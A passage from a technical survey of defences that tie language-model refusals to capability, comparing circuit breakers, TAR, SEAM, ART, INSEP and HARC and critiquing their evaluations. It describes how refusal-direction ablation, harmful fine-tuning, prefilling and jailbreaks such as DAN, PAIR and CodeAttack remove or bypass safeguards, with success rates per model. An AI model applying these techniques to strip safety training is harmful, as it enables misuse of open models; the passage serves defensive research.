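This loss pushes harmful activations away from where they were, but it doesn't specify where they should go. Zou and colleagues mention sending them towards the refusal direction but leave that to future work. Circuit breakers therefore link harmful content to an interruption, which may not be a refusal. This is close to recognition coupling, but some recognition-coupling scores could miss it. For instance, refusal evidence compares words typical of refusals with words typical of compliance, and a model that produces gibberish may write neither.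 A judge computing an attack success rate would count the same gibberish as a successful defence.

Cost coupling raises a similar problem. The retain term appears to protect ordinary ability, since the Llama 3 model's score on MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation, only went from 8.05 to 8.00. Nothing in the loss makes that ability fall if somebody later removes the refusals. The method should instead make the model worse at the harmful task, which is what matters to an attacker. A cost ratio computed from MMLU would not measure that damage.

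Zou and colleagues examined their models' activations on a few harmful answers whose openings they had written. In the Llama 3 example, the cosine between the activations before and after training changed sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the model had generated any text. The activations also often grew much larger, although the loss has no term for their size. These results suggest that the training had its intended effect, but they don't measure coupling because they involve neither refusal nor general capability.

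Another method trains a classifier to read the model's activations without changing them. If the classifier flags any token of an answer as harmful, the system always replaces the answer with a refusal, which makes this recognition coupling by construction. But the classifier is separate from the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

### TAR

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, trains a model on what happens to it after an attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeat these steps:

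1. Take the current weights θ and simulate a harmful fine-tuning attack on them. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points along the attack, calculate a tamper-resistance loss L_TR for the attacked weights. For refusal, this is the DPO loss above, so it is low if the attacked model still prefers refusals.
3. Calculate the gradient of that loss, apply it to the original weights and discard the attacked ones.
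4. In the same update, include a retain loss that preserves performance on harmless text.

The whole objective is:

λ_TR · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_ret · L_ret(θ)

The retain loss L_ret is the ordinary loss for predicting harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's current activations and those it had before this phase. Step 3 approximates the gradient, because changing θ also changes the path of the simulated attack, and an exact gradient would require differentiating through every step of that attack. Tamirisa and colleagues write the attacked weights as θ + δ and treat δ as fixed, so they can apply a gradient calculated at the attacked weights directly to the original ones.

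TAR is designed to make refusal durable, and this can raise the cost ratio even if the attack does no more damage to capability. The ratio's denominator is the drop in refusal, which is smaller when refusal is durable. Suppose an attack lowers a model's capability by 2 points and its refusal rate by 80 percentage points, giving a ratio of 0.025. If TAR limits the drop in refusal to 10 points and the capability loss stays at 2 points, the ratio rises eightfold to 0.2.

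TAR's retain loss applies only to the unattacked model, so the objective neither rewards nor penalizes capability after an attack. Yet Tamirisa and colleagues report that capability falls in a version of TAR that suppresses weapons-related knowledge. When this safeguard survived an attack, the model's accuracy on other subjects was also low, whereas many of the comparison methods kept their accuracy in preliminary experiments. The researchers consider this drop acceptable because preserving capability is the attacker's problem. The drop looks like cost coupling, although TAR doesn't train for it. It may not carry over to the refusal version, which trains the attacked model to prefer refusals, whereas the knowledge version trains it to be as uncertain as possible about the next token.

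Kuo and colleagues report some figures for the refusal version, but only for ablation. After ablation, their TAR model's MMLU score rose from 47.4 to 48.4, which suggests no loss of capability. However, the similarity of its answers to reference answers on everyday instructions fell from 28.9 to 21.6, which suggests a substantial loss.

Adding TAR also lowered the model's starting MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4. This drop is the capability lost by adding the safeguard, while cost coupling concerns the capability lost by removing it. A large initial drop can even hide coupling, because it leaves less capability to lose. Guessing scores 25 on MMLU, so the TAR model had only about 22 points left to lose, compared with 43 for the undefended model.

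### SEAM

SEAM's loss contains the gradient cosine itself. With g_h and g_b as the gradients on harmful and benign answers, Wang and colleagues minimise:

L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_h, g_b)

L_refuse is the supervised loss on refusals described above. L_unlearn is minus the logarithm of the loss on harmful answers. Minimising L_unlearn makes those answers less probable, so the attack takes longer. The logarithm keeps this term from dominating. L_unlearn falls by 0.69 when the loss on harmful answers rises from 2 to 4, but by only 0.10 when that loss rises from 20 to 22.

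At each step, the program draws a batch of harmful answers, a batch of refusals and a batch of benign answers, calculates how each term changes with the weights, and updates the weights accordingly. The cosine is the difficult part. To lower it, the program must know how the gradients themselves change as the weights move, which depends on a table H of second derivatives. For a model with 7 billion weights, the table would have 49 quintillion entries. Wang and colleagues avoid building it by nudging the weights a small distance ε in a direction v and recalculating the gradient g:

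H v ≈ [ g(θ + εv) − g(θ) ] / ε

The approximation gets worse as ε grows, but if ε is too small, numerical error swamps the difference between the two gradients.

Wang and colleagues also trained versions with one term missing. Without L_refuse, the model's general performance was close to guessing. Without L_unlearn, attacks reduced capability less. Without the cosine term, the model largely kept its capability through the attacks, which is good evidence that this term causes the collapse. Benign fine-tuning still worked on the full version, which reached 89.7% on sorting news articles, compared with 90.0% for the original model. This check matters because a model that collapsed under any further training would be fragile in general, and the collapse wouldn't show that its capability depends on its safety.

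So SEAM should increase both the capability lost to harmful fine-tuning and the overlap between harmful and benign updates. Mode subspace overlap ignores sign, so it would be 1 for two gradients that point in exactly opposite directions. There is no similar reason to expect SEAM to increase the capability lost to ablation, or to strengthen recognition coupling beyond what refusal training already gives. Kuo and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this for ablation, where their SEAM model's MMLU score fell from 63.0 to 61.5 and its score on everyday instructions rose from 31.3 to 35.1.

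Wang and colleagues' main evidence about the gradients is a plot of gradients from 100 harmful and 100 benign batches, calculated for one weight matrix in a middle layer. They used principal component analysis, which reduces many dimensions to a few, to plot the gradients in two dimensions. The harmful and benign gradients are mixed together in the undefended model but fall on opposite sides of the plot in the SEAM model.

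But the plot leaves out the component along which the gradients vary most, because harmful and benign gradients differ along it in every model, including the undefended one. Principal component analysis also normally subtracts the average before plotting, which can make two vectors look opposed when they are not. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The plot suggests that training changed how the gradients are arranged but doesn't establish that the cosine is negative across the model.

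### Latent adversarial training and ReFAT

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), a comparison of attacks and defences, describes two related methods that disturb the model's activations h during training. Latent adversarial training searches for the disturbance δ, up to a set size, that makes the model behave worst, then trains the model to behave safely despite it. In its general form, the objective is to choose weights θ that minimise the maximum of L(θ, h + δ) over those disturbances. ReFAT needs no search because its disturbance is always a simulated ablation of the refusal direction, and the loss is low if the model still refuses. Like TAR, both methods train refusal to withstand tampering and have no term that makes removing it reduce the model's capabilities. ReFAT could even lower a recognition score while improving resistance, because the model may learn to refuse without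 using the usual refusal direction. The angle between that direction and the harmfulness direction would then matter less to whether it refuses.

### Expected and measured effects

The table compares the four main methods on the measures of coupling. "Trained for" means the quantity appears in the method's loss. "Measured" means researchers have measured it, at least roughly, in models trained this way. "Only expected" means the entry is inferred from the loss alone.

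| Measure | Standard refusal training | Circuit breakers | TAR | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lost under ablation | Measured: small | Only expected: small | Measured: mixed | Measured: small |
| Capability lost under fine-tuning and other tampering | Measured: small to large, depending on the attack | Measured: small for at least one attack | Measured: small for at least one attack | Measured: large under strong fine-tuning |
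| Overlap of safety weights and capability weights | Measured: low | Only expected: little change | Only expected: little change | Only expected: little change |
| Overlap of harmful and benign updates | Measured: above chance | Only expected: little change | Only expected: little change | Only expected: higher |
| Gradient cosine | Only expected: not strongly negative | Only expected: little change | Only expected: little change | Trained for: negative |
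| Cosine of harmfulness and refusal directions | Measured: varies by layer | Only expected: little change | Only expected: little change | Only expected: little change |
| Effect of recognition on refusal | Measured: present, strength varies | Trained for, but as interruption | Only expected: somewhat stronger | Only expected: little change |

"Little change" means only that the training loss gives no reason to expect a change. Training often has unplanned effects, as TAR's drop in accuracy shows. The entry for TAR's effect on recognition is slightly more definite because TAR's DPO loss rewards refusal of harmful requests in many attacked versions of the model. This might strengthen whatever links recognition to refusal, or equally some cruder trigger.

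Most of the measurements are in the first column because researchers usually study coupling in ready-made models. The entries for circuit breakers and TAR under tampering come from Hossain and colleagues, who tested 21 models. For each one, they found an attack that raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the model's score on a harder version of MMLU by at most a tenth. This sets an upper limit on the capability lost under the best attack they found, which is the loss an attacker cares about.

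Some evidence also bears on recognition in the defended models, but it is hard to interpret. Kuo and colleagues ablated an undefended model, a SEAM model and a TAR model, had each generate 128 tokens, and plotted the activations. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart in the TAR model and closest together in the undefended one, which matches the order of the models' resistance to ablation. They take this as evidence that a strong safeguard needs to tell the two kinds of request apart.

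By that point, however, the activations also reflect what the model has just written, and refusals produce different activations from helpful answers. A model that refuses more harmful requests would show a wider gap between harmful and harmless requests for that reason alone. When Kuo and colleagues examined an ablated undefended model before it started writing, the two kinds of request were clearly distinguishable there too. The plots therefore can't show whether TAR improves recognition of harmful requests or merely preserves refusal.

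### Scores that a method was trained on

A single model trained with SEAM can make the gradient cosine appear to predict resistance across a group of models. Suppose a researcher measures the cosine in five models, one of them trained with SEAM, and then fine-tunes all five on harmful answers. The SEAM model has the most negative cosine and resists best, but the other four might show no relationship between cosine and resistance. SEAM's cosine is low because Wang and colleagues put it in the loss, and the same training also changed the probabilities the model assigns to harmful answers and refusals. The result would be evidence that SEAM works, but it would give a developer little reason to expect the cosine to predict the next model's resistance.

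Training can also improve a score without producing the property that the score is supposed to indicate. Tamirisa and colleagues saw something like this while developing TAR. They first tried a tamper-resistance loss that rewarded a high loss for the attacker. The model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss stayed low at later steps. An evaluator who checked only the early steps would have thought the defence excellent. In the version of TAR designed to restrict knowledge, rewarding uncertainty instead eventually blocked the attacker throughout the simulated attack.

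Wang and colleagues drew the batches for their gradient plot from the same two datasets they used for training, so even fresh examples from those datasets would show only that the effect extends to similar text. In a better test, they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked the model with the other seven, and capability still collapsed under strong attacks. This is good evidence for the method because the outcome is separate from the training target and the data differ. It doesn't test whether the cosine predicts resistance, which would require several models with different cosines.

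Training and testing can also overlap by accident. After releasing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a bug had made their test attacks present data in orders already used in training. With the bug fixed, the model still resisted attacks of 500 steps, but its resistance to 1,000-step attacks varied from run to run.

Circuit-breaker training aims to lower the cosine similarity between a model's old and new activations on harmful text. A low value shows that the rerouting worked on that text, but an attacker can search for inputs that the developers never tried. Zou and colleagues had tested a kind of attack that alters the numbers representing the input. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few changes to this attack and raised its success rate to 100%. Real users can't usually alter these numbers, and Schwinn cautions that the finding may not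 carry over to more realistic attacks.

More independent evidence has to come from measures that are not part of a method's training loss, such as the gradient cosine in a TAR model or the drop in capability after ablation in a SEAM model. Kuo and colleagues' ablation results suggest that coupling is not a single property. Harmful fine-tuning degrades a SEAM model's capabilities, but ablating its refusal direction reduces them about as little as it does in an undefended model.

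## Does tight coupling protect against removal of the refusal direction?

Cost coupling should be easier to check under ablation than under other attacks, because an evaluator can edit a model cheaply and give the edited copy the same tests as the original. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of ablating a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. Their 2024 results suggested that ordinary chat models have very little cost coupling. For the largest model in each of five families, ablation changed MMLU scores by between −1.4 and +0.1 points, and scores on school mathematics by between −0.7 and +1.5. These changes are small partly because the researchers, as a sensible attacker would, compared many candidate directions and kept one that removed refusal while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

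Ablation still worked much better on some models than on others. With their default instructions, the ablated Qwen 72B complied with 78.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and Llama 2 70B with only 4.4%. Coupling, measured as capability lost to ablation, can't explain the gap, since Qwen lost 0.7 points on MMLU and Llama 2 gained 0.1. Without its default instructions, Llama 2's rate rose to 62.9%, so most of its apparent resistance depended on text that anyone running the model can delete.

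Results for newer models are more mixed. In *Willing but Unable* (2026), ablating the refusal direction in three Qwen2.5 programming models reduced refusals to zero or nearly zero, and more than 93% of the code they wrote was still syntactically valid. This is a weak test of capability, because valid code can still do the wrong thing. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) covers four models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Ablation generally lowered their scores on hard tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, which the paper interprets as a sign that refusal is partly entangled with capability.

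Removing refusal may really harm capability here, but the researchers estimated the direction from the chains of thought, so it could include features of reasoning that have little to do with refusal. It was also quite different from the direction they found at the end of the prompt. An attacker might therefore be able to remove a different direction with less harm to capability.

### SEAM and TAR under ablation

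Kuo and colleagues came closest to testing whether a defence that couples safety to capability also resists ablation. They ablated the refusal direction in an undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and in versions defended by SEAM and TAR. The last column of the table shows the fall in MMLU divided by the rise in attack success.

| Model | Attack success on AdvBench | MMLU | Similarity to reference answers on everyday instructions | MMLU points lost per point of attack success |
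|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5% → 97% | 68.0 → 67.0 | 31.6 → 34.5 | 0.011 |
| SEAM | 0% → 96% | 63.0 → 61.5 | 31.3 → 35.1 | 0.016 |
| TAR | 4% → 62% | 47.4 → 48.4 | 28.9 → 21.6 | −0.017 |

The SEAM result is the most informative about coupling. Harmful fine-tuning can wreck a SEAM model's general abilities, so by that measure its safety is tightly coupled to its capability. But ablation succeeded almost as often as on the undefended model, and at SEAM's ratio, raising compliance from 0 to 100% would lower MMLU by only 1.6 points. This makes sense because ablation involves none of the training steps that trigger SEAM's damage.

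TAR's ratio is negative because its MMLU score rose after ablation. But on everyday instructions it lost 7.3 points, or 0.13 per point of attack success, while the other two models improved. So whether TAR has the lowest or highest ratio of the three depends on the capability test. Kuo and colleagues suggest that ablation can raise a score by undoing damage that safety training did to the model's ordinary representations, or lower it by damaging those representations.

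The ratios also combine results from different attacks. The attack success rates come from the full search over 96 ablated versions, but the capability scores come from a single version chosen in advance. When Kuo and colleagues chose one version on a validation set, attack success on AdvBench was 84% for SEAM and 30% for TAR, which would change the ratios to 0.018 and −0.038. They don't specify which set of requests they used to choose the version for the capability tests, and that choice could change the ratios a lot. The version chosen for HarmBench raised attack success on SEAM from 1% to only 8%. If they ran the capability tests on that version, SEAM's ratio would be about 0.21. For a ratio to be trustworthy, the compliance and capability scores must come from the same ablated version.

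Kuo and colleagues' figures for TAR conflict as well. For the full search on HarmBench, their main results give an attack success rate of 33%, but their comparison of smaller and larger searches gives 77%. For AdvBench, the two figures are 62% and 68%. TAR's figures agree on the third set of requests, BeaverTails, and SEAM's agree on all three. The 77% fits better with the rest of the search comparison, in which 20 random versions already succeeded on 66% of requests, because a search over all 96 versions can't succeed on fewer requests than a search over some of them. If 33% is right, ablation hardly raised the TAR model's compliance, which was 29% before any attack. If 77% is right, TAR's protection on HarmBench is much closer to that of SEAM, which had an attack success rate of 93%.

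Even the 77% may overstate the effect of ablation. A single random version of the TAR model complied with 30% of HarmBench requests, about the same as the unedited model. Some of the rise to 66% with 20 versions may come from having 20 slightly different models, and so 20 chances to get a response that the judge labels harmful. Removing random directions the same number of times would measure how much of the rise this explains.

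Kuo and colleagues ran the same attack on smaller models, using BeaverTails:

| Llama model size | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 68% | 38% | 16% |
| 3 billion | 59% | 41% | 22% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 73% | 26% |

SEAM appears to protect the smaller models somewhat. But the researchers also tried prefilling, which starts the model's answer with a few compliant words. Adding it to ablation raised the rate for the 3-billion-parameter SEAM model from 41% to 80%, while prefilling alone reached only 20%.

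TAR's advantage over SEAM doesn't hold in every model family either. In small Qwen models, ablation succeeded on 16% of requests with SEAM and 26% with TAR. In small Gemma models, it succeeded on 80% with SEAM and 76% with TAR, compared with 93% for the undefended model. Three of Kuo and colleagues' tables also report different rates for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM (38%, 43% and 23%). If these come from separate training runs, repeating the same training can change the result by 20 percentage points.

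### Is TAR resistant, or just weaker?

The lower success rate of attacks on TAR would support coupling only if removing refusal made the model less capable. The model may instead have already been too damaged before the attack to give harmful answers. Its MMLU score was about 20 points below the undefended model's, and it refused 2.4% of harmless requests, compared with 0.1%. It also was not consistently better at refusing harmful requests. With no attack, it complied with 29% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7% for the undefended model.

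But low general ability can't be the whole explanation. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained several defended versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in *INSEP*, and these scored about 47 on MMLU, the same as the much larger TAR model. Kuo and colleagues' ablation succeeded on 68% of BeaverTails requests with the undefended 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 26% with TAR. A model can evidently score as low as TAR on MMLU and still comply with most harmful requests once its refusals are removed.

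However, a model damaged by training may fail differently from a small one. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) proposed hiding the refusal direction by replacing the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and correcting later parts of the model to compensate. This raised the refusal score after ablation by only 2.16 points on Llama 3 8B. On Gemma 2 9B it raised the score by 14.70 points but damaged utility more. When Brugere and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5 7B, harm after ablation was only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. The low harm score overstates the defence, because only 54% of the responses were coherent and 53% answered the question directly. The model's MMLU score had also fallen from 78 to 66.

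Kuo and colleagues didn't report coherence or directness for TAR. Its similarity to reference answers fell by a quarter after ablation, which suggests that the edited model wrote worse text, and a judge looking for harmful content may have counted some poorly written answers as safe. Their explanation is that TAR suppresses harmful behaviour more strongly because it trains against simulated attacks. Both effects are plausible, and the published figures can't separate them. The fall on everyday instructions is the only sign of cost coupling.

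### Training a model to withstand ablation

Kuo and colleagues' remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), ablates the model during training. It searches for the layer where ablation most increases the probability of harmful answers, then adjusts the original weights so that the ablated copy is less likely to give those answers. Another term in the loss keeps the unablated model refusing. ART has no term that makes ablation damage general capability, so it aims at durable refusal, as TAR does, rather than cost coupling.

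They added 200 steps of ART to a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, with and without the other defences:

| Starting model | Ablation success without ART | With ART | Harmless requests refused without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93% | 49% | 0% | 11% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3% | 9% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5% |

The undefended model's rise in benign refusals makes it substantially less useful, but the rise seems too small to explain a 44-point fall in attack success. TAR's benign refusals fell, so ART doesn't always cause excessive refusal. Similarity to reference answers on everyday instructions dropped by 0.9 points in the undefended model and rose slightly in the other two. Ablation still succeeded on about half or more of the requests in every case.

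Brugere and colleagues tested ART alone, circuit breakers and five other defences on eight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They didn't include TAR or SEAM. These are the average harm scores for most of the defences, on the same scale from 0 to 1, after ordinary ablation and after an automated search for the best ablation settings:

| Defence | Ordinary ablation | Automated search |
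|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.820 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.436 | 0.506 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.371 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.281 | 0.571 |
| Refusal aliases (seven models) | 0.126 | 0.215 |
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.081 |

The results behind these averages differ widely between models. Circuit breakers made practically no difference to ordinary ablation in Qwen2.5 7B, where harm was 0.797 with them and 0.801 without. In Mistral 7B they reduced harm to 0.011, but only 62% of the responses were coherent. ReFAT, which trains on simulated ablation, did worse on average than no defence. Brugere and colleagues ran each method at its published default settings, and tuning them raised most methods' overall scores, so the table may understate how well some of INSEP's competitors can perform. Still, the same training method can give strong protection to one model and almost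 none to another. A developer would therefore have to measure coupling in each trained model rather than infer it from the training method.

INSEP is Brugere and colleagues' own defence, and it challenges the idea that resistance to ablation requires tight coupling. It makes the refusal direction hard to estimate. Let p be how far an activation lies along the estimated direction. The training reduces:

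d = (mean of p for harmful prompts − mean of p for harmless prompts)² / (variance of p for harmful prompts + variance of p for harmless prompts)

If the two means are 4 and 0 and both variances are 1, d is 8. If the means are equal, d is 0, and an attacker who subtracts one mean from the other finds almost nothing to remove. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's refusals and its ordinary answers. None of them ties refusal to general capability, and the defence left Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score unchanged at 78.

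In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, INSEP reduced the AUC for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones along the refusal direction from 0.997 to 0.488, which is about chance. But a linear classifier free to use any direction still reached 0.999, compared with 1.000 in the undefended model. A probe that measures only recognition coupling would therefore give nearly the same score to the undefended model, which ablation breaks, and the defended one, which resists it.

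Brugere and colleagues then ablated the direction that best separated the prompts. In the undefended model, this raised harm from 0.08 to 0.40, while ablating the ordinary refusal direction raised it to 0.54, so the best-separating direction had less control over refusal. It also separated the prompts from the first layer, before any processing related to refusal, and they concluded that it tracks what the prompts are about.

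The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions would be hard to interpret in an INSEP model too. Refusal directions estimated from separate samples of prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the undefended model, but only about 0.8 after INSEP. A coupling score based on that angle would therefore partly reflect which prompts the evaluator sampled.

INSEP's results come from its inventors, who drew their attack prompts largely from the same sources as the training prompts. Harm in the Llama model was similarly low with attack prompts from a separate source. But when the attack could search over several token positions, worst-case harm in that model reached 0.33, compared with 0.80 without the defence. The inventors didn't test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model.

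### Safety training during pretraining

The defences described so far all modify a finished chat model. Developers can also build safety into pretraining, the first stage of training. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) ablated six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had varied the pretraining data. Some versions had learned only from text that a filter judged safe. Others had also learned from unsafe passages rewritten as educational material, harmful text marked with tags, examples of refusals, or all of these. The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation.

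After ablation, the version with every ingredient still refused most harmful prompts and changed the least. The version with filtering and rewritten passages refused more harmful prompts than any other before ablation, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. Ordinary behaviour may therefore be a poor predictor of resistance. Adding tags to the version with filtering and rewritten passages made its refusals much more durable, and adding refusal examples also helped.

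Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combined training spreads safety through the model's representations, whereas training on refusals alone is the most fragile. The first claim is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect, because they measured refusals, not how widely the model represents safety. The second goes beyond their experiment, because none of the six versions was trained on refusal examples without the rewritten passages, and the version trained on both held up fairly well.

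The study's method for estimating the refusal direction also has a problem. The researchers describe subtracting each group's own average from its activations before looking for the direction of greatest variation. This removes the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which the usual method relies on. The direction they found evidently affected refusal, because many models lost refusals when it was removed. But if a model kept its refusals, it might have resisted ablation, or the researchers might have removed the wrong direction. They also didn't run a capability benchmark, so the study can't show whether the more durable versions had tighter safety-capability coupling.

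### Models with several refusal directions

If several directions control refusal, removing one may leave most refusals in place. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested this on four sizes of Qwen3, a family of reasoning models. Besides the usual difference of means, he used a method that trains a classifier on the activations and finds the directions along which its prediction changes fastest. These are the success rates after ablation:

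| Qwen3 model | Difference of means, one direction | Winninger's method, one | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| 4 billion | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| 8 billion | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| 14 billion | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing up to 10 random directions left refusal rates unchanged in the two larger models, so damage from the extra edits doesn't explain the rise in the 8-billion-parameter model. Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in more dimensions. That may be true within Qwen3, but it isn't a general rule, since Arditi and colleagues eliminated most refusals in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model by removing one direction.

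It is also unclear what the extra directions represent. Pushing the 8-billion-parameter model along the main direction made it refuse harmless requests, but the second soon made it produce nonsense, and the third and fourth had little effect. Winninger used compressed versions of the models, and his two automated judges agreed only 84% of the time.

The 14-billion-parameter model kept most of its refusals even after Winninger removed five directions, and its MMLU score fell. Tight cost coupling would produce roughly this result. But Winninger can't explain the drop and suspects a limitation of his method, so it is too early to credit coupling.

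*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares five pairs of older and newer open models. After methods that remove refusal directions, the newer model retained between 1 percentage point less refusal than the older one and 37 points more. After a method that optimises the weight edits without looking for directions, the range was from 26 points less to 34 more. The ranking of two models could therefore depend on the method. Young also limited how much each edit changed the probabilities of an answer's first token, a common check for damage that takes little compute, but this did not limit the loss of capability. Capability tests are therefore needed to bound the utility lost to ablation.

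The number of refusal directions ablated matters as much to a coupling score as the choice of capability test. Ablating the usual single direction in Qwen3 8B produces 7% compliance, which might lead an evaluator to conclude that the model's refusals are tightly coupled to its capabilities. Ablating five directions raises compliance to 73%, and Winninger found that the model kept its MMLU score after several directions were removed.

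## Does tight coupling protect against adversarial prompts?

Recognition coupling is most likely to protect a model from attackers who can only send prompts, because they can't edit the weights or remove a direction from the activations. Chua and colleagues tested it against such attackers using HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), their method for training the harmfulness and refusal directions to activate together.

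### Where jailbreaks fall on the harmfulness-refusal plane

They first plotted successful jailbreaks on a plane, with activation along the harmfulness direction on one axis and activation along the refusal direction on the other. Both readings come from just before the model starts its answer. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the two directions are nearly at right angles, plain harmful requests activated both and harmless requests activated neither. Three families of attack landed in different places:

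| Attack | Disguise | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | The model plays a character without rules | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Another language model keeps rewording the request | Negative | Active |
| CodeAttack | The request looks like a programming task | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests |

PAIR only partly fits Chua and colleagues' account, in which jailbreaks suppress one direction or both. Its successful prompts activated the refusal direction and the model still complied, so activation along that direction at layer 27 is evidently not enough to produce a refusal. The results were also less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B, where DAN and PAIR both showed moderate to high activation along both directions.

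They then looked at the first 32 tokens of the answers, using a second pair of directions estimated from answers instead of prompts. Answers to DAN and PAIR prompts strongly activated both directions, even though PAIR's prompts had looked harmless. The model's activations therefore reflected the harm as it wrote the answer, but by then it had started to comply. CodeAttack answers produced a weaker but still distinguishable signal.

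### How HARC couples the two directions

HARC therefore applies its coupling loss at two points, before the answer and during it. Let p_harm be the cosine between the model's activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between its activation just before the answer and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the loss is:

L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

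The margin m is 0.5. If p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the loss penalizes any positive activation:

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

The loss has the same form during the answer. Two other terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. The program applies the coupling at two to four layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions are far apart, and re-estimates the directions every 200 steps because training gradually moves them.

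The coupling loss has a separate term for each direction, and no term makes one depend on the other. A model could reach a low loss by learning to activate the two directions separately on the same training requests. The cosine between them rose in the trained layers and the layers after them. This is a useful check because the loss doesn't include that cosine, but it doesn't show that recognition causes refusal.

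### How much did attacks weaken?

Chua and colleagues attacked each model with PAIR, CodeAttack, persuasive rewordings (PAP) and nested fictional scenes (DeepInception), using 100 harmful requests per attack. A language model scored each answer from 1 (refuses) to 5 (fully complies), and they rescaled the average to between 0 and 1. They call this an attack success rate, but it measures average severity. A result of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers complied fully and the rest refused, or that every answer scored 2.

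The comparison included ordinary fine-tuning, DPO, circuit breakers, RepBend (which bends internal representations along safety directions) and CAST (which adds a refusal signal while the model runs). The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous. The capability score is the average of five tests.

| Method | Attack score, Llama | Attack score, Qwen | Harmless requests refused, Llama | Harmless requests refused, Qwen | Capability, Llama | Capability, Qwen |
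|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 0.632 | 10.9% | 9.1% | 0.668 | 0.714 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.257 | 23.9% | 33.9% | 0.647 | 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 0.324 | 48.8% | 16.5% | 0.645 | 0.703 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.509 | 11.3% | 5.7% | 0.666 | 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.019 | 87.8% | 100% | 0.551 | 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 0.589 | 28.3% | 12.6% | 0.559 | 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.133 | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.670 | 0.717 |

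HARC reduced the average attack score by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen, without reducing average capability. DPO on Llama and RepBend on both models achieved lower attack scores, but only by refusing far more harmless requests. RepBend refused nearly everything on both models. Its score of 0.019 on Qwen is little evidence of resistance to jailbreaks, because the model also refused every harmless request.

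The comparison with circuit breakers is hard to interpret. Chua and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on different harmful data, and on Qwen the method stayed weak even after they lengthened the training and tried other layers. On Llama it came close to HARC overall and did slightly better against CodeAttack (0.277 versus 0.290).

Ordinary fine-tuning is a more informative baseline because it used the same training data. HARC's attack score was 41% lower on Llama and 48% lower on Qwen. But the baseline also lacks the term that preserves answers to harmless requests, so the difference doesn't isolate the coupling loss. A further experiment does, by adding the terms one at a time. These averages leave out DeepInception:

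| Training | Attack score, Llama | Attack score, Qwen | Harmless requests refused, Llama | Harmless requests refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.631 | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.180 | 0.312 | 23.9% | 33.9% |
| Refusal and preservation terms | 0.233 | 0.400 | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| With coupling before the answer | 0.120 | 0.147 | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| With coupling during the answer | 0.113 | 0.217 | 7.8% | 10.4% |
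| With both (HARC) | 0.120 | 0.173 | 3.5% | 2.6% |

Adding the full coupling loss to the refusal and preservation terms lowered the attack score from 0.233 to 0.120 on Llama and from 0.400 to 0.173 on Qwen. This is good evidence that the coupling loss makes these attacks less effective. The coupling loss accounts for about 30% of HARC's total improvement on Llama and half on Qwen, and the other two terms account for the rest.

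Coupling at both points protected no better than coupling at one, though it produced the fewest refusals of harmless requests. The CodeAttack results also fit the proposed mechanism in only one of the two models. Coupling during the answer should help most against this attack, because the code disguise hides the harm at first. It did on Llama, scoring 0.220 compared with 0.270 for coupling before the answer. On Qwen, coupling before the answer did better, scoring 0.270 compared with 0.330 for coupling during it.

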